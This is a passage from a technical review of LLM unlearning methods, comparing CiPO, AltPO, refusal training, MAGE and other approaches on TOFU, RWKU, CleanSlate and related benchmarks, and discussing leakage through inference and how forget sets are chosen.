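$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log p_\theta(y_c\mid q)-\frac{\beta}{|y_s|}\log p_\theta(y_s\mid q)-\gamma\right).$$

$\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the false response should be preferred. The model also continues ordinary training on the false responses and the retain set. Fresh samples let the loss act on what the model currently reveals, including leaks that appeared only after earlier training.

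CiPO treats every sampled answer as the rejected response, without checking whether it leaks anything. If the model answers with a third name, the loss trains it to prefer Kao, although neither name is true. The preference gradient vanishes only when the model reproduces the prepared response. CiPO therefore trains the model towards one false answer per question, whereas AltPO did better with several.

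#### Results on invented and real people

On the 10 per cent split of R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning added, CiPO scored 0.55 for forgetting in the answers and 0.45 in the reasoning, where 1 is best, and it reduced utility from 0.72 to 0.66. Training the model to respond "I don't know" in both the answers and the reasoning gave forgetting scores of 0.96 and 0.91 but cut utility to 0.11. The forgetting scores favour refusals because they drop when the output shares words with the true answer, and replacing a true name with a false one leaves the other words in the sentence unchanged.

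The comparison of general ability on R-TOFU has a more serious problem, because some of the runs may have started from the wrong model. NPO and all the refusal methods scored zero on GSM8K, a maths test, even after unlearning only the 1 per cent split, while CiPO scored between 0.56 and 0.61. Li and colleagues had rejected the benchmark's public model because it also scored zero and had a perplexity of 603 on Wikipedia text, compared with 52 for the replacement they trained. They state that all the experiments used the replacement, but the models trained to say only "I don't know" have perplexities between 540 and 587, which, like their zero maths scores, look more like the public model's results. If the refusal runs did start from the public model, their maths scores don't measure the effect of refusal training.

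The real-person test avoids this problem because it needs no extra fine-tuning beforehand. It uses 260 questions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had answered correctly twice, such as when Daniel Defoe was born. Half form the forget set and half the retain set. The table gives results for this model and then for a Qwen-based one. It shows the percentage of correct answers and rates leaks in the reasoning from 0 to 1. R²MU is a version of RMU for reasoning models.

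| Method | Forget answers correct | Leak in reasoning | Retain answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80 / 82 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 79 / 78 |
| "I don't know" for reasoning and answer | 26 / 4 | 0.25 / 0.06 | 39 / 6 |
| "I don't know" for the answer only | 5 / 26 | 0.64 / 0.85 | 10 / 30 |
| Reasoning that ends in "I don't know" | 55 / 1 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 50 / 0 |
| R²MU | 35 / 25 | 0.45 / no reasoning left | 70 / 26 |
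| CiPO | 32 / 34 | 0.44 / 0.48 | 81 / 74 |

CiPO is easily the most selective method here, but the abstract's claim of "completely removing knowledge" is wrong, because the model still correctly answers about a third of the questions it was meant to forget. The retain figures also overstate how much other knowledge it keeps, because they were measured on the same questions that training used to preserve that knowledge.

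The ablations, on R-TOFU's smallest split, are consistent with AltPO's. After the warm-up alone, which teaches only the false responses, the model had forgotten almost nothing. Removing the preference loss reduced forgetting most, and using fixed samples instead of fresh ones also reduced it substantially.

#### Does the model have to write its own falsehoods?

Li and colleagues argue that unlearning is more stable and efficient when the responses use the model's own style and vocabulary, because they stay close to what it already tends to write. They also argue that such responses avoid contamination from another model. Li and colleagues didn't test these claims by having a different model write the responses.

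For short answers, Mekala and colleagues tested alternatives written by a base Llama-2-7B that had not been trained on TOFU. These gave a forget quality of 0.71, compared with 0.74 for alternatives written by the model being unlearned, and slightly better utility and coherence. They also note that an outside model can't leak a fact it never learned. However, their prompt includes the true answer, so the outside model could still copy some of it.

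Style may matter more for several paragraphs of reasoning than for one sentence. But matching it can make training harder. Li and colleagues report that the false and true responses were so similar that the preference loss had trouble separating them, so they added the warm-up.

### Refusals or plausible alternatives

Training a model to refuse the forget questions can make it refuse everything, but this risk depends on the loss and the data. On TOFU's 10 per cent split, Mekala and colleagues' tuned refusal method kept a utility of 0.59, close to the original 0.62, and JensUn++ refusals did little damage on SUITE. In the real-person test, the Qwen-based model trained on reasoning that ends in "I don't know" answered none of the retain questions correctly. That test makes this failure more likely, because a random split of the questions can put the same person in both the forget and retain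 sets.

Training a model to give plausible false answers can also affect its answers on subjects outside the forget set. Mekala and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on RWKU that trained a model, without a retain term, to prefer false facts about famous people. The model also started inventing things about people outside the forget set. They added retain training to AltPO to prevent this.

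Even if the model gives invented answers only to forget questions, those answers are false claims about the person whose data someone asked to remove. Mekala and colleagues propose training on several alternatives, so that the model is less sure of any one, and then filtering out uncertain replies. The average probability of AltPO's replies to forget questions fell from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.78 with five. At 0.78, the replies still seem too confident for a filter to catch reliably, and Mekala and colleagues didn't test one. For real people, a refusal or one of ReLearn's vague answers is safer, provided the loss keeps the model from responding the same way to questions outside the forget set.

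The main argument against refusals is that they reveal what the developer removed. Li and colleagues make this argument without testing it, and the paper they cite for it is about jailbreaking. Mekala and colleagues provide some evidence by rating how much each reply reads like gibberish and using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the ratings with the reference model's. On TOFU's 1 per cent split, every refusal was coherent, but the refusing model's ratings still differed from the reference model's (p = 7 × 10⁻⁶). The test found no significant difference for AltPO (p = 0.72).

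That result depends on the model. On the 10 per cent split with Llama-3.2-3B, the test also detected AltPO, at 3 × 10⁻⁵, though it detected refusals far more strongly. The test only measures how clean the text looks, so it can't detect a false answer that is fluently written.

An outsider can often tell that a model has been trained to give false answers. UnStar's model named the Enchanted Academy, Mystic School or Arcaneum depending on how the question about Potter was worded, and a model that knows a fact doesn't usually change its answer with the wording. Training on one fixed falsehood would make the replies more consistent, but anyone can look up the truth about a real person. If a model knows Defoe's novels but confidently gets his birth year wrong, a reader may take it for an ordinary mistake. Confident wrong answers to every question in a deletion request, however, reveal the request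 almost as clearly as refusals would.

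## What do paraphrases and counterfactuals fail to cover?

Paraphrases and false answers are both written for questions already in the forget set, so they inherit its gaps. The set may omit facts that imply the target, or other facts about the same person. If someone has only named a song or a book to be forgotten, there may be no forget set until a developer chooses the text.

### Facts that imply the target

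Suppose a model must unlearn that Mount Fuji is a volcano. Wei and colleagues point out that it may still retain the facts that Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Anyone who asks for those two facts can infer that Fuji is a volcano.

Paraphrasing the direct question doesn't stop someone from inferring the forgotten fact from other answers. A forget set could include a hundred phrasings of "What kind of mountain is Fuji?", and training would make "volcano" less likely after each. But a person could still ask what is at the summit and how craters form, then conclude without the model's help that Fuji is a volcano. These questions have different answers, and neither the paraphrases nor a false answer to the direct question changes those answers. A good retain set may even preserve this way of inferring the fact, since SUITE trains the model to keep facts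 about the same subject, such as the crater.

To measure such leaks, Wei and colleagues took 200 facts that each of two models held confidently from YAGO3-10, a public database of over a million facts. After unlearning, they asked the model whether related facts were true, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as options. They kept the facts it affirmed with reasonable confidence and looked for chains of up to three that led from the target's subject to its object. An OpenAI model then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts supported the target. The score is the average relative fall in that rating:

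$$\text{UES}=\mathbb{E}_e\left[\frac{f(G_e,e)-f(G'_e,e)}{f(G_e,e)}\right].$$

Here $e$ is the target fact, $G_e$ and $G'_e$ are the supporting facts before and after unlearning, and $f$ is the rating. A score of 1 means that the model no longer affirms any fact that supports the target. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also computed the score using only the model's answer about the target.

The table shows five of the 40 runs. NegGrad+ works much like GradDiff. The last column shows what share of answers about unrelated neighbouring facts stayed the same.

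| Model and method | Forget data | Target alone | With supporting facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | Questions | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, SCRUB | Questions | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | Sentences | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NegGrad+ | Sentences | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCRUB | Questions | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

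Wei and colleagues report that counting the supporting facts lowered the score by at least 20 per cent in most runs. Relative drops exaggerate the problem where the model had forgotten almost nothing. For example, one drop of 108 per cent is a fall from 0.037 to −0.003. Only 12 of the 40 runs scored above 0.6 on the target alone, and counting the supporting facts lowered those scores by between 0.02 and 0.30. Only two of the 12 left at least 80 per cent of the neighbouring answers unchanged. SCRUB on Qwen scored nearly the same with the supporting facts as without them, but it changed about four in ten neighbouring answers.

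The remaining facts often let someone guess the target without being certain of it. In one printed case, the model had stopped confidently affirming that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge also knew which fact to look for, and the database supplied the questions. Someone who didn't already suspect that the firm created the building would learn less from the same answers.

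Whether any of this counts as failure depends on the purpose of unlearning. A model retrained without the statement that Fuji is a volcano would still learn about the crater, so keeping that knowledge is not a failure by the standard of a retrained reference model. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-level unlearning, which removes the influence of particular examples and suits privacy requests, from knowledge-level unlearning, which removes everything a model could learn from those examples. Leakage by inference is a problem for knowledge-level unlearning.

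#### When the model does the reasoning

Sometimes the model itself takes the extra step of linking an indirect question to the forgotten fact. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to forget Stephen King. It gives a "don't know" answer when asked who wrote *The Shining*, but names King when asked for the author of the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance.

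Their method finds such questions automatically. Before unlearning, it queries the model about the target, splits the reply into single facts, and then queries the model about the names in those facts. It follows fewer names at each step, which keeps the graph small. For the famous people in RWKU, the graph averages about 58 names at depth one and 140 at depth three. The method turns paths through the graph into questions with one or more steps, and the test uses only those the model could answer before unlearning. The generated questions covered about 78 per cent of RWKU's own questions.

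Shah and colleagues tested 12 method variants, including ULD. Their ranking of the methods agreed with earlier benchmarks, but their multi-step questions exposed failures that those benchmarks had missed. They conclude from the models' hidden activations that the models process direct questions mostly through one dominant pathway, which unlearning disrupts, but often process multi-step questions through others that stay intact. If so, further rewordings of the direct question would probably go through the same dominant pathway. This explanation can't apply to ULD, though, because ULD doesn't change the main model's activations.

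Multi-step questions could go into a forget set, because the answer is still the name to remove, but Shah and colleagues used them for testing. A good loss might make training on them unnecessary, since a model trained with JensUn++ revealed nothing on SUITE's indirect questions about the Challenger. However, those questions require less reasoning than the one about Jack Torrance.

For chains that end outside the model, unlearning would have to remove the supporting facts, some of which are ordinary knowledge. Wei and colleagues instead tried a longer list of target facts. Going from 50 to 100 facts left the gap large as long as the model retained its other knowledge. Even longer lists narrowed the gap, but by damaging the model's knowledge of surrounding facts.

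### Facts nobody listed

TOFU provides all 20 questions about each author, but a real request to forget a person comes with no such list. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning when the developer has only a name.

They had the model write questions about a TOFU author, answer them, and check each question-answer pair five times with the options in shuffled order. They kept the pairs it accepted every time, which gave 20 per author, the same number as TOFU's official list. The table compares the two forget sets on Llama-2-7B-chat, averaged over 20 authors unlearned one at a time.

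| Method | Forget quality, official list | Forget quality, self-generated | Probability of true answers, official list | Probability of true answers, self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GradDiff | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

NPO did best with the official list and worst with the self-generated one. Each figure was measured when forget quality first peaked, so some of the difference in probability may be due to runs stopping at different points.

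Ma and colleagues blame missing facts, and they define a measure of *knowledge coverage* to test this. Let $S_T$ be the full list of question-answer pairs about the author, let $m(i)$ be the pair in that list most similar to forget example $i$, and let $B$ be BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|S_T|}\sum_{j\in S_T}\;\max_{i:\,m(i)=j}B(i,j),$$

where a pair that is no forget example's closest match contributes zero. The formula makes it easy to see why paraphrases don't help. A forget set with exactly one of an author's 20 facts has a coverage of 0.05. Nine faithful rewordings all match that same fact, whose term is already at its maximum of 1, so ten examples still give 0.05.

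The self-generated sets had a coverage of 0.31. Replacing a quarter of their pairs with official ones raised it to 0.45, replacing half to 0.60, and replacing three-quarters to 0.79. Forget quality rose with coverage for most methods, and model utility stayed about the same. The set always had 20 pairs, so extra updates can't explain the gain, as they might for ULD and BiForget. But the official pairs were also the test questions, so some of the improvement may come from training on the test wording. Swapping in paraphrases of the official pairs would have ruled that out.

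Asking the model for more questions worked less well. Increasing the number of pairs from 10 to 40 raised coverage only from 0.21 to 0.41 and took about 36 rounds of questioning instead of one. Forget quality improved, but every method except refusal training lost utility.

#### Searching the model's memory

*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing facts more systematically. Its method, *MAGE*, asks the model about the target ten times and keeps names that recur in at least two or three replies, depending on the benchmark. It then asks about the target again in connection with each name and builds a graph of the model's associations. Links in the graph become forget questions whose answer is the target, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. Paths that avoid the target become a *neighbour set* for retention, with answers like Ed Sheeran.

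The next table shows results for eight famous people unlearned from Llama-2-7B-chat with NPO, without a neighbour set. Scores measure overlap with the correct answers, so a lower score on the target means more forgetting.

| Source of the forget set | Score on the target | Score on neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| RWKU, from Wikipedia and GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| *Opt-Out*'s dataset, from Wikipedia and GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.45 |
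| Ma and colleagues' self-generated questions | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MAGE | 0.33 | 0.40 |

MAGE removed the most without any outside text, while Ma and colleagues' simpler questioning removed nothing. But every set that caused more forgetting also caused more loss of knowledge about the neighbours. MAGE's score on TriviaQA, a general quiz, fell from 0.41 to 0.17, so the claim that it preserves overall utility doesn't hold with NPO.

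In their main runs, Li and colleagues required the forget set to cover most of the target, with a threshold such as 90 per cent. When they relaxed this requirement, forgetting weakened and scores on neighbours stayed fairly stable. In a comparison with TOFU's author profiles, MAGE's search recovered books, awards and a birth year that direct questioning had missed, but it missed the parents' jobs, the most frequent attribute.

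One result suggests that the forget set doesn't always need correct facts. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 mark MAGE's forget questions as correct or incorrect, then varied the share of correct ones from none to all. Gradient ascent worked about equally well at every share. This is probably because the answer is always the target's name, so even a question based on a false fact makes the name less likely. In Ma and colleagues' questions, the answers are the facts themselves, and a false one would make the wrong words less likely. MAGE's coverage may depend mostly on reaching enough contexts in which the model would output the name.

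The neighbour set improved retention slightly. Replacing it with Wikipedia text lowered the score on neighbours from 0.584 to 0.564 with ordinary retain training and from 0.616 to 0.603 with a KL term. Forgetting was very slightly stronger with the Wikipedia text. The retention result agrees with the earlier evidence in favour of retain data close to the target, but a difference of one or two points on eight people is weak support.

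### Choosing text for a request

A music publisher may ask a developer to stop a model from reciting a song without knowing which training documents contain the lyrics. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) studies how to turn such a request into a forget set. Its benchmark, *CleanSlate*, has 50 books and 4,616 songs from the American charts. The model should forget the exact text of a work but keep its knowledge about that work and its ability to recite others.

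They cut each work into overlapping windows, using the first 100 characters of each window as the prompt and the next 100 as the continuation. A window is *extractable* if the model gives the exact continuation a probability of at least 0.001. This threshold is demanding because, if 100 characters make about 25 tokens, each token needs an average probability of about 0.76. Each request lists 50 works with enough extractable windows.

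The experiment compares three ways of choosing the forget set. BM25, a standard keyword search, ranks training documents by the words they share with the work. Infini-gram finds exact stretches of the work in the training data. The third uses every window of the work itself instead of searching the training data. These include the test windows, so Jha and colleagues treat it as a check on the experiment rather than a practical method.

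With SimNPO, averaged over six models, the searches removed 21 to 22 per cent of the extractable windows from the requested works and 23 to 26 per cent from other works. Using the requested works' own windows removed 99 per cent from those works, but also 86 per cent from the others.

Searches struggle partly because a famous text is scattered across many documents. In one training collection, parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents, including a code file, a news report and a sandwich review. A search can miss some of these, and the documents it finds bring unrelated text into the forget set. A new song can also match text in a collection that predates it. About a fifth of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" does, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

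But selection alone doesn't explain the weak result, because the same forget sets worked very differently with other methods. UNDIAL trains the model towards its own predictions after lowering the score of the token to forget. Each cell below gives the percentage of extractable windows removed from the requested works, the percentage removed from other works, and the average change in general ability in percentage points, over three models.

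| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | 11 / 19 / −0.2 | 98 / 84 / −1.3 | 33 / 36 / −12.7 |
| BM25, later training data | 7 / 20 / −0.6 | 93 / 87 / −5.3 | 37 / 48 / −20.5 |
| Infini-gram, later training data | 8 / 21 / −0.4 | 85 / 79 / −2.0 | 35 / 44 / −17.6 |
| The work's own windows | 100 / 85 / −5.1 | 100 / 84 / +0.1 | 68 / 66 / −5.9 |

The best forget set depends on the method. Direct windows lowered general ability by about five points with SimNPO but not at all with UNDIAL, while retrieved text did little harm with SimNPO and a lot with RMU. The forget sets also differed in size, and therefore in the number of updates, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of the text's content.

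No combination affected only the works it was meant to remove. A developer worried about copyright may not mind if a model can no longer recite other songs, but with SimNPO and direct windows, Llama-3.1-8B also lost 38 points on a set of reasoning tasks, and Qwen3-8B lost 22 points on questions about the content of the songs and books. The same damage to other works appeared when requests covered 100 works instead of 50.

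The request in this task covers only the wording, so a paraphrased verse in the forget set would train the model to lose content it should keep. Paraphrases do matter when a request is to remove the content, but the overlap measure used to trace a work through the training data counts only exact matches. It misses paraphrases and translations, and even a change in capitalization can break a match.

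#### Text derived from the forget set

Jia and colleagues tested unlearning on text that reuses content from the forget set in different words. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn one novel. Fan-fiction sentences appeared less forgotten the further they were from the novel in the model's internal representation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had also trained on the fan fiction, so a reference model retrained without the novel would recognise those sentences too.

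In their main experiment, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set and generated sentences that this training made more likely, even though they lie far from anything in the set. They then compared the forget set with these derived sentences on 18 unlearned models, whose forget sets covered a novel, toxic comments and biological-weapons text. In 61.1 per cent of cases, the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation, and the derived sentences usually appeared less forgotten. The procedure deliberately looks for distant sentences, so the figure describes hard cases rather than typical ones.

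The derived sentences would be an obvious addition to a forget set because they express what a model learns from the text, not just the text itself. Jia and colleagues used them only to test how well existing measures detect what remains after unlearning.
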